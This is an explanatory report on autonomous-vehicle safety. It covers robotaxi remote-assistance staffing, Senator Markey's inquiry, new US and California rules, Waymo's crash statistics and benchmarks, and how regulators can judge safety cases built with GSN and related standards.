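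Koopman, the safety researcher, argued that after a mishandled power cut, regulators should require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake, not only dark traffic signals, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). In an earthquake, a car might face rubble, people in the road and a dead phone network all at once, and knowing about the power cut would help with only part of that. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for federal rules on remote operations, with backup capacity for catastrophic failures.

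Smith argues that a car has not reached a minimal risk condition on its own if it pauses in an active traffic lane to wait for an answer, in a way a human driver would not. He thinks such a car is arguably at automation Level 3. The engineering professor Billy Riggs favors nearly the opposite remedy. He told CBS News that less human involvement would be safer, that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and that regulators had required one. Riggs and Smith would probably still agree that a car should be able to leave an intersection without waiting for a person.

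### How a small team gets overwhelmed

A hypothetical fleet shows how quickly such a queue can form. Suppose 2,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The average number of helpers busy at any moment is

$$2{,}000 \times \frac{30}{3{,}600} \approx 17$$

A team of 25 is enough. If requests arrive independently, the standard formula for call centres shows that about 4% of cars have to wait for a free helper, typically for about 4 seconds.

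Now the power fails, and each car asks again after every 6 minutes of driving. The 25 helpers can answer 3,000 requests an hour at most, so each of the 2,000 cars gets an answer only once every 40 minutes. It spends 6 of those minutes driving and half a minute being helped. For the remaining 33 minutes or so, it waits. In general, once every helper is busy, the average wait is

$$W = \frac{Ns}{c} - D - s$$

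where $N$ is the number of cars, $s$ the time per answer, $c$ the number of helpers and $D$ the driving time between requests. The table shows what happens with a larger team.

| Helpers | Answers per hour | Average wait | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3,000 | 33.5 minutes | 1,675 |
| 50 | 6,000 | 13.5 minutes | 1,350 |
| 100 | 12,000 | 3.5 minutes | 700 |
| 154 | 18,480 | Almost none | Few |

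Doubling the team would still leave two thirds of the fleet waiting. The company would need six times its normal staff, probably within minutes and perhaps at three in the morning. Events much smaller than a citywide power cut could also cause trouble. A 50% rise in requests would keep all 25 helpers busy, and a software update that made every car slightly more hesitant could cause such a rise.

The normal staffing level works because cars usually need help independently of one another. In an emergency, the requests are correlated because the same unlit traffic lights, flood or closed bridge causes all of them. If a thousand cars need the same answer, one person can give it to all of them. Waymo's information about regional power cuts works roughly this way. However, a mistake in a shared answer could also affect the whole fleet.

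The model overestimates demand on the remote centre by assuming that a car never resolves its own question while it waits, but it also underestimates demand by leaving out cars that block each other and passengers or police who call the same centre.

Waymo told Markey that it has about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet that then had more than 3,000 cars. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, compared with one for every 80 in the example. Whether 70 is enough depends on how often the cars request help, and Waymo keeps that figure secret.

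### What seven companies told Senator Markey

None of the seven companies would disclose how often their vehicles need help. May Mobility and Waymo called the figure confidential business information, and May added that companies' numbers would not be comparable. Motional disclosed only that the share of its remote interactions involving unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% in 2022 to about 6%. The mix of requests therefore changed, but the total could have risen or fallen.

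The table combines the companies' letters with the figures that Markey's office obtained in follow-up questions.

| Company | Where the helpers work | US driving licence | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | All | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | All | 100–140 on average, 500 at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | All but a few with disabilities | 300 to the helper, 80 back | No |
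| Nuro | United States | All | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | All | Not given | Up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | About half | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | No, but has a 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | United States | All | 333 at worst | No |

Waymo's use of helpers in the Philippines drew the most attention. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, confirmed the practice at a Senate hearing on 4 February, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026). Markey's office objects that distance adds delay, that foreign laws may apply to the data, and that a foreign licence doesn't show that a helper knows American roads. Waymo replied that delay depends more on the route through the network than on physical distance, and that its American centres have the same delay even though they are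 more than 1,000 miles apart. It trains the Philippine staff on local road rules and leaves complex emergencies to a team in the United States.

According to Markey's figures, Waymo's overseas link is slower by only a tenth of a second. The harmful delays in San Francisco came from a queue, which a faster link would not have shortened. Link delay matters most at Tesla, where a person may be driving remotely, but Tesla gave no figure for it. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and acknowledges that nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance.

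The licence is also a rough measure of competence. A Michigan licence doesn't show that its holder knows Texas's rule about a left-turn lane beside a loading bus. A test on the laws of each state where the cars drive would be better evidence, and a company could give it to staff anywhere. Where staff work could, however, make a real difference to data security.

Remote staff's working hours vary between companies. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts. May Mobility's agents get lunch and a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Tesla's agents typically spend 7.5 hours in the seat. Waymo's work shifts of about nine hours and can log out whenever they feel tired. Waymo also withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. This quickly removes careless agents, but it could also discourage people from reporting errors that nobody else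 has noticed. Aurora promises not to retaliate against staff who report fatigue or safety concerns.

Waymo also pointed to a 2025 audit by the German testing company TÜV SÜD, which found that Waymo's programme followed the industry's best practice for remote assistance. The auditors spent several days at one of Waymo's centres. Their audit is useful evidence about training and procedures, but auditors who watch an ordinary shift don't see what happens when hundreds of cars need help at once.

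### New rules and bills

Markey published his findings on 31 March 2026 and asked NHTSA to investigate. In his letter to the agency, he accepted that remote helpers may be "an important redundancy mechanism". The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) also promised a bill covering the location, qualifications and response delays of remote staff, with reporting requirements. He does not appear to have introduced it yet. His earlier bill, the AV Safety Data Act, would require companies to report unplanned stoppages.

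In July 2026, NHTSA began its first update of federal guidance on automated vehicles since 2017, with remote assistance among the topics, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). The guidance is not binding. Earlier that month, the agency had warned developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reported that Representative Kevin Mullin of California then introduced a bill to set national standards for such encounters.

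California has gone further with Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. It requires companies to notify local governments of systemwide failures and to have local technicians who can attend incidents. It also allows local penalties for blocking emergency operations. Most of it takes effect on 1 July 2028, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

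The stricter version that passed the state Senate would have required both remote drivers and remote assistants to work in the United States and hold California licences, and it set remote staffing standards, according to EIN Presswire's *Senator Dave Cortese's SB 1246 Strengthening Oversight and Public Safety Standards*. The Legal 500's summary of the final law mentions location and licence rules only for remote drivers. If assistants are exempt, the final law's location and licence rules would not have covered the agent who answered "No" in Austin or Waymo's staff in the Philippines.

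### What an assessor should demand

An assessor should start with the figures on remote help that companies withhold: how often the cars request help, how often a person responds before the software resolves the situation itself, and how often that response changes what the car does. Companies can give these figures to a regulator in confidence, which addresses most of the commercial objection to disclosing them. The figures for the busiest hour matter more than the yearly averages.

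The assessor should also see the exact wording of every question that can release a stopped car, the available answers, and the images the helper receives. To measure the helpers' error rate, the company can mix recordings with known answers into ordinary requests. As with runtime monitors, if helpers reviewed about 300 recordings of loading buses without wrongly answering "No", that would support a miss rate of 1% or less. The recordings should be spread across many helpers, night shifts and busy periods, because a rested expert who knows about the test will do better than a helper at the end of a long shift.

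The claim that cars reject bad advice needs a direct test. On a closed track, testers can put a car behind a bus with flashing lamps and have the remote helper say that the lamps are off. They can then have the helper suggest one path through a coned-off lane and another with a dummy in it. A car that refuses only the path with the dummy is protected against some collisions, but a helper who misreads the scene can still mislead it.

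Finally, the company should rehearse an emergency with its real staff and software, using simulated cars. It should send in ten times the usual number of requests, then close one call centre, then cut the network. The assessor needs to know the longest waits as well as the average, and where each car was while it waited. Location matters because a car that has pulled over can wait half an hour for an answer, but a car stopped in the middle of an intersection has to be able to leave without one.

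## Setting the safety target and reading the crash record

Even a driverless car with good sensors, a sensible fallback and reliable remote help will eventually injure somebody. A regulator therefore has to decide how much harm is acceptable, and then whether a company's crash record shows that its cars cause less than that.

### Four definitions of "safe enough"

Average human driving is the easiest target to measure. A fleet meets it if it has fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same area, whose rate is calculated from police records and traffic counts. But that rate includes drivers who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) caution that a crash rate below this average doesn't make a car "safe".

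The UN and EU rules set a stricter standard. UN Regulation No. 157 and the EU regulation of 2022 treat risk as unreasonable if it is "increased compared to a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, point out that neither text defines risk or safety, though both clearly allow for some remaining risk. The new UN rules also refer to a competent and careful human driver. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they apply this standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers could compare the car with a reference driver or check its behaviour.

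Nobody records how many miles careful people drive, so their crash rate has to be estimated. Suppose impaired, distracted and speeding drivers cover 10% of all miles and have half of all injury crashes. Everyone else then has the other half of the crashes on 90% of the miles, so their crash rate is about 56% of the average. Different assumptions about these shares would give a different safety target.

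Waymo's reference driver is a model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". A conflict begins when another road user does something, such as pulling out of a side street, that will end in a collision unless somebody reacts. Waymo compares how its software and NIEON handle the same conflict, including how severe any collision is. Favarò and colleagues explain that the company scores scenarios in groups, with different pass marks for different groups. The comparison measures how well the car responds to someone else's mistake, but it is much less useful for judging whether the car should have been going slower beforehand, which was the main open question after the collision with the girl in Santa Monica.

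British safety law takes another approach, which does not require a comparison with human drivers. A company must reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. That means adopting every available safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

The same vehicle can meet one of these targets and miss another. Suppose a fleet has 150 injury crashes in 100 million miles, where average drivers would have 380 and careful drivers, by the guess above, about 210. Its cars also fail to stop for 1 in 50 school buses that are loading children. The company has rejected a lower speed near schools that would prevent five injuries and add a few seconds to each trip.

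| Target | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average human driving | 150 injury crashes against 380 | Met |
| Competent and careful driver, judged by crash rate | 150 against about 210 | Met |
| Competent and careful driver, judged by behaviour | A careful driver stops for a loading bus | Not met |
| Modelled attentive driver | The cars avoid more simulated collisions than the model | Met |
| As far as reasonably practicable | Slower driving near schools is cheap and prevents injuries | Not met |

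An experimental shuttle might crash more often than average drivers even though its maker has made every affordable improvement. A regulator should set the safety target before a company sees its results, because a company that chooses its target afterward can usually find one that it meets.

### What the crash studies found about injuries

Waymo publishes far more data than its competitors. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million "rider-only" miles (with no human driver) in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. On its safety page, Waymo compares these cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with a human benchmark for the same places.

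| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The 95% figure comes from only about three crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. If the benchmark is exactly right, a count of three is consistent with a true reduction of 85% to 99%. The figure for all injuries is more precise because it comes from about 183 crashes, against a predicted 1,024. On the same assumption, that count is consistent with a reduction of roughly 79% to 85%.

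The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. They had 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93 predicted, but 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169 predicted. A car stopped at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

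Waymo's peer-reviewed papers cover fewer miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Kusano and colleagues found an 80% lower injury-crash rate over 7.1 million miles in 2024. Their 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in intersection crashes. The overall reduction in injury crashes has therefore stayed close to 80% as the fleet's total mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

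These percentages depend on the human benchmark, which Waymo's researchers build from police records. People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, whereas Waymo has to tell the federal government about any crash with an alleged injury. The researchers therefore divide the police figure for injury crashes by 0.68. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's reduction would be 74%. The researchers don't correct the figures for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat better than they are.

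The human benchmark also has to cover the same kinds of roads that the autonomous cars drive on. Waymo excludes freeway driving from both its own record and the benchmark, and gives more weight to human crashes in the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the available traffic counts are yearly averages.

It is easy to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles, and both drivers' miles count toward the human total. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Dividing Waymo's crashed cars by its miles and comparing the result with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would overstate its crash rate relative to human drivers' by a factor of about 1.8.

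The IIHS study is a useful check because its researchers handled under-reporting differently. They read federal reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' Level 4 vehicles between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Of these crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% interval: 60% to 75%). For crashes with nonfatal injuries, the reduction was 81% (68% to 89%).

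The judgement about police reports is subjective, but Teoh and colleagues counted every "maybe" against Waymo. Their mileage figures come from Waymo, because no federal rule requires anyone to report mileage.

The two human benchmarks differ much more than the headline results suggest. In San Francisco, the benchmark is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS study and 6.71 in Waymo's. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest is probably due to geography, since Waymo gives extra weight to dense districts while the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area. Waymo's reduction in San Francisco is 76% by the IIHS figures and 90% by its own, though the two also cover different years. The exact percentage is therefore much less certain than the existence of a large reduction.

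Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human-driven vehicles in general. The reduction was still 90% when compared with the newest human-driven vehicles, which often have automatic braking and similar aids. Modern safety equipment therefore explains little of the gap.

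Empty cars explain some of the drop in injury crashes. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes involved a Waymo with nobody aboard, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. That is a good answer because it uses an outcome that doesn't depend on the number of passengers.

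None of these rates applies to Tesla, Zoox or Baidu. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the types of crash reported by every company that files with the US regulator. This comparison doesn't need mileage data, but it can't show how often any company's cars crash.

### What the record shows about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even a fleet of thousands of cars produces little evidence about them. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is $r$ per mile and it drives $n$ miles. If deaths occur independently, the chance of seeing none is $e^{-rn}$. The highest rate still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

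$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than the American rate of the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles.

The human rate has barely changed since. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) puts it at 1.10 for 2025, which makes the requirement 273 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the requirement to 303 million miles. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives a rate of 1.12 for the half-year,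 which would lower the requirement to 268 million.

A fleet that is safer than human drivers can easily fail this test. One with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 273 million miles without a death, and each death increases the number of miles needed to pass.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.10 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 273 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
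| 2 | 572 million |

Koopman says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo would need to drive a billion miles before anyone knew how its fatalities turned out. His estimate is reasonable, because average drivers would be involved in about 11 deaths over that distance, and a fleet with five or fewer could be shown to be safer. A fleet 80% safer than average would almost certainly have five or fewer.

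Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the original figure, but they include at least one death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car hit him and drove off, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reported that a man in Dallas died in August 2026, after the period Waymo's figures cover, when a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Other people's driving appears to have started both crashes. A fair comparison still has to include such deaths, because the human rate includes deaths in collisions that one of the drivers could not have prevented.

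The national rate is also a poor match for a city taxi, since it covers freeways and country roads. The IIHS study offers a better comparison, with human drivers in Waymo's cities, excluding freeways. They were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been involved in fatal crashes about six times over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

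The upper limit on Waymo's fatal crash rate is about 1.7 per 100 million miles if its cars have been in one fatal crash, which is below the human figure, and 2.3 if they have been in two, which is above it. The IIHS study found no fatal crashes up to the end of 2024, and the motorcyclist's death comes from federal data for June 2025 to May 2026. Neither source covers January to May 2025 or June 2026, and one more fatal crash in either period would put the limit above the human figure.

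Waymo says it has driven too few miles to report a separate result on deaths. The New Republic reports that the company has withdrawn a claim to be "already reducing traffic injuries and fatalities". The best indirect evidence on deaths is its low number of serious-injury crashes, since avoiding those should also avoid many deaths. Waymo has also simulated fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But human crashes don't include the fatal mistakes that only software would make, such as failing to store where a pedestrian was a second earlier.

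### Do good averages outweigh odd errors?

Supporters of driverless cars think the injury record should matter most. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, said the cars should not be judged on "a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reported. By Waymo's figures, average drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same distance. The freeway incursions that led to California's ban injured nobody. Waymo also cites a RAND study that found deploying cars only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones.

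An overall crash record can stay excellent while a particular type of failure gets worse. If Waymo's cars had injured children in ten more crashes at school buses, its reduction in injury crashes would have been 81% instead of 82%, but no regulator would regard the two records as practically the same.

Koopman and the law scholar William Widen argue that safety should therefore cover more than net harm. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues think existing definitions of risk already allow for this if "harm" includes damage to things people value besides their health, such as obedience to the law. The disagreement is mostly about vocabulary. On either view, a company can't offset repeated illegal passes of school buses with fewer collisions at intersections.

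Critics also worry that a fleet may reduce total injuries while putting some group at greater risk. The IIHS data could not rule this out for cyclists, because Waymo had only three crashes with them and its rate could have been anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo's larger record is fairly good evidence against a higher risk to cyclists, with 9 cyclist injury crashes against a predicted 65. For road workers, police officers directing traffic and children outside schools, there is no human rate to compare with, because nobody counts how often human drivers encounter them.

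The comparison also leaves out some harm. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo car onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it was not qualified to drive, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. According to Understanding AI, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison counts only crashes with contact, so it excludes this one because nothing touched the Waymo. The company has a fair reason for this rule, since police records don't list untouched vehicles either. But Understanding AI found that most of Waymo's own mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place, so the rule may leave out more harm caused by Waymo cars than by human drivers.

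The strength of the evidence from a new city depends on the severity of the crashes being counted. Atlanta first appeared in Waymo's results in June, when Waymo (2026) reported that its performance "remains strong". By the end of that month, its cars had driven 8.6 million miles there and had about 7 injury crashes, compared with a benchmark of 56, which is persuasive evidence about injuries in general. They had no serious-injury crashes, but average drivers would have had only about two, with roughly a 15% chance of having none. Waymo's listed 100% reduction in serious injuries there therefore means very little. Koopman adds that most of the miles come from places with fairly easy driving conditions, and Waymo acknowledges that its data include no appreciable snowfall.

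A new software version raises the same problem. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. If an update doubled the injury-crash rate, the number of such crashes in a two-month period would rise from about 23 to about 46, and the company would notice. If it doubled the rate of serious-injury crashes, there would be about one extra crash every six months, which could take years to distinguish from bad luck. Outsiders would have even more trouble, because Waymo's headline figures combine all software versions. The company says, correctly, that splitting the figures by version would make each result less certain, but when they are combined, years of good driving can mask a recent decline.

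People also disagree about whether driving that is safer per mile makes a city safer overall. Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) points out that traffic deaths in San Francisco went from 26 in 2023 to 27 in 2025 despite Waymo's growth. This is weak evidence, because Waymo still drives a small share of the city's miles and such small numbers vary by chance. The stronger argument is that cheap robotaxis could draw people away from public transport and create extra traffic.

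Waymo replies that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% before crashes rose, but its effect on crashes depends on what share of its miles replaces human driving. Its cars have 18% of the human injury-crash rate, so they reduce injuries if that share is above 18%. In California, only about 52% of its miles had a rider aboard in the third quarter of 2026, so roughly a third of the passenger miles would have to replace human driving. The required share could be smaller if many riders would otherwise have taken a ride-hailing car, which also drives empty between trips. Waymo may well meet this threshold, but Streetsblog found that the company offered no proof that it was getting people out of their own cars.

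Favarò and colleagues, safety researchers at Waymo, call choosing between averages and individual failures a "false choice" and say that a company needs both total crash rates and evidence of acceptable behaviour in single events. They also separate predictions made before release from crash results collected afterwards, which can confirm or contradict the predictions. Koopman could accept most of this. But Waymo publishes its crash totals in detail and not its pass marks for single events, so outsiders can check only the half of the evidence on which the company does best. A regulator can correct this by asking for failures per encounter, such as illegal passes per loading school bus, and refusing to let a good injury rate offset a bad result.

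## Assessing the safety case as a whole

Crash rates, calibration results and tests of remote helpers each support one narrow claim about a driverless car. The safety case combines these claims into an argument that the car is acceptably safe in its ODD. A reviewer who has checked every test still has to check the argument itself, because sound evidence can be used to support the wrong claim, or one that leaves out much of the danger.

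### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the car stops for loading school buses". Evidence is something a reviewer can examine, such as a test report or a driving log. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it is easy to leave out. Suppose a developer reports that the car stopped for a bus in each of 400 track runs. Those runs support the claim only if the buses on the track resemble the ones on the road and the software tested is the version now in service. Both conditions are further claims that need their own evidence.

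Many industries draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN calls a goal. Below it, a parallelogram holds the strategy, which is how the author has split the goal into smaller ones. Those smaller goals have their own rectangles further down, and circles at the bottom point to the evidence. Boxes at the side give context, such as the definition of the ODD, and ovals hold assumptions and justifications. A reader starts at the top and checks at each level whether the lower goals, if all true, would make the upper one true.

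SACE, the University of York guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, provides GSN patterns that developers can fill in. The top goal is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The strategy splits this goal into operation inside and outside the defined operating context, so a developer can't complete the case just by showing that the car drives well within its ODD. Inside the context, the argument depends on finding the hazardous scenarios and mitigating all of them.

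SACE also puts a small black square on the diagram wherever the reader needs a reason to trust something the argument takes for granted. One is attached to the list of hazardous scenarios, so the developer must argue separately that the list is good enough. Even if the developer showed that the car handles every hazard on the list, the safety case would still fail if the list left out buses with broken lamps.

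### What the standards and guides add

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for a release. The main documents cover different parts of this work, so a developer will probably need several of them.

The third edition of UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, came out in 2023. According to *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), the standard lists the minimum topics for a safety case to address but does not prescribe how to structure the argument. For the school bus, it is mainly useful for catching topics the case has left out.

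ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of a whole ADS, including how sensing, braking and fallback should work together to stop the car. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the AI components inside the vehicle. A reviewer using it would check whether the training images include enough buses with dirty or sunlit lamps, and whether the developer kept the test images separate.

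York's AMLAS method, published in 2021, gives argument patterns for a single machine-learning component, covering its safety requirements, data, training and deployment. SACE covers the system around that component in eight stages, from the operating context to verification. Version 1.1, issued in July 2026, revised the verification stage.

SACE has limits that matter for a taxi fleet. It covers work done before deployment, concentrates on a single vehicle, and relies on an existing definition of "sufficiently safe". A sound case about one car at one dark traffic signal would not have covered the rush of requests in the San Francisco power cut. A fleet operator needs a branch of the argument that covers such a rush, and SACE provides no pattern for one.

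### One branch in full: the unreadable school bus

The claim "The vehicle responds safely when it cannot tell whether a school bus is loading" is too vague to test because it does not define "safely". A workable version is that the car does not pass a loading bus and does not wait anywhere that creates a greater danger. The context would include the city, the traffic law and the exact software version. The natural strategy is to follow events in order.

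| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car detects the bus | Runs with different buses, distances, light and obstructions |
| It notices that the lamps are in doubt | Recorded cases with known answers, including those where the car was confident and wrong |
| It waits, in a safe place | Runs with the bus just beyond a junction, a bend and a rail crossing |
| It gets a correct answer, from a better view or from a helper | Test recordings mixed into helpers' normal work, with missed loading buses counted separately |
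| The company monitors the outcome | Logs of every bus encounter, compared with an outside record |

A reviewer should add up the failures along the branch instead of grading each row separately. Suppose the car meets 10,000 loading buses whose lamps it can't read at first. It overlooks 10 of them (0.1%). It wrongly concludes that the lamps are off at about 100 of the remaining 9,990 (1%). It moves off too soon at about 49 of the rest (0.5%). It refers a fifth of those still left to helpers, who wrongly clear about 20 of them (1%).

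Although every step works at least 99% of the time, the car still passes about 179 of 10,000 loading buses, or one in 56. If the target were one in 1,000, even perfect helpers would not be enough, since 159 failures would remain. Most of the work has to go into detecting when the car is uncertain. By the rule used earlier for rare events, showing that the whole branch meets the target would take about 3,000 representative encounters without a failure.

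The reviewer then looks for defeaters, whether in the claim itself, the evidence or the reasoning between them. This branch has at least six.

*The car sometimes classifies the lamps as off with high confidence when they are on.* It then registers no uncertainty, so it doesn't wait or ask. To address this, the developer can search its loading-bus recordings for confident mistakes, using the method described earlier, and report the results separately for low sun, rain and each type of bus.

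*The car may wait in the wrong place.* If the bus has stopped just past a rail crossing, a car that stops behind it could be on the tracks. Closed-track tests at a mock crossing would address this concern if they showed the car waiting before the crossing until there is room on the far side.

The helper may see no more than the car's sensors detect, so the developer needs trials in which the helper's correct answer is "out of view", and logs showing that the car does not move after receiving that answer.

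*Help may arrive late when schools open.* Buses across a city load children at about the same time, so requests for help tend to come together. The developer can respond by rehearsing with the number of requests expected on a school morning. It can also show that the car waits safely without a reply, so that a delay would be an inconvenience rather than a danger.

*The software has changed since the tests.* Retraining a network to recognise cyclists better can alter how it responds to buses. Developers can address this directly by rerunning the branch's tests on the release version. With hand-written code, they can sometimes show that a change could not have affected how the software responds to buses, but this is much harder with a large network.

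*The company may count only the violations that somebody reports.* Some school districts mount cameras on their buses to record drivers who pass illegally. If those cameras recorded 20 illegal passes by the company's cars and the company's logs list 12, the monitoring sub-claim is false, even if the official failure rate is low.

A developer can launch without defeating every objection. For example, it can admit that it has no good data on sunlit lamps and keep its cars off school-bus routes when the sun is low. The safety case then has to include that restriction and a claim that the cars obey it.

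### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo has published its method for building a safety case, but not the case itself. Favarò and colleagues (2025) list the twelve criteria that the company reviews before it releases a new configuration.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, poor specifications and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
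| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its test |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to other road users' mistakes, against a model driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowings and strandings |
| Rules of the road | Compliance per mile or per encounter |
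| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Scenarios that could badly injure someone, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Each software bug, by the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", with deadlines for resolving them |
| Field safety | New dangers in service, with the option of suspending it |

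Approval passes through three levels. Each testing method has an owner, who reports the results and recommends targets. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then decides. It can approve a release but limit the conditions, cap the fleet's mileage, divide that mileage between cities or introduce the software gradually. These options are sensible, because a yes-or-no vote puts pressure on everyone to approve.

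Waymo uses judgement to combine the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet add such different risks into one number, that no criterion formally outranks the others, and that a single event has in the past blocked a deployment. But nothing they publish rules out letting an excellent predicted collision rate make up for a weak result on traffic law when Waymo decides whether to release software. A regulator who won't accept that trade-off needs a fixed minimum for each criterion.

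Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, but the paper gives no figures for any of the twelve criteria. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure, and they refer readers to other papers for how Waymo sets some of its targets. The need for agreement is a good reason not to impose one company's numbers on everybody, but it is a weak reason for a company to withhold the numbers it already uses.

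The people who write and review the safety case all work inside Waymo. A separate team writes it, led by certified safety experts who are independent of the people who developed or run the testing methods. The owners of those methods check that the team has described their work correctly, and another reviewer looks for bias.

Waymo's team writes its safety case in tables of plain language, which the company considers easier to use and maintain than GSN diagrams. For each method, the team has to support the sub-claims that the acceptance criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the software meets it. This division helps an outside reviewer judge the criterion separately from the evidence. For example, if the criterion allowed one illegal pass per 200 loading buses and tests showed one per 300, the evidence would show that the software met the criterion, but the team would still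 have to justify allowing one per 200.

Aurora, the driverless-lorry developer, put a GSN diagram of its safety case framework online. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five branches support it: the vehicle is proficient in normal driving, fail-safe when something breaks, and resilient to misuse and unavoidable events, and the company keeps improving and is trustworthy. The last branch is unusual, and it is valuable because it covers failures that have no obvious place in a case confined to the vehicle. Cruise's failure to tell regulators about the dragging in San Francisco, for example, would be a defeater under "trustworthy".

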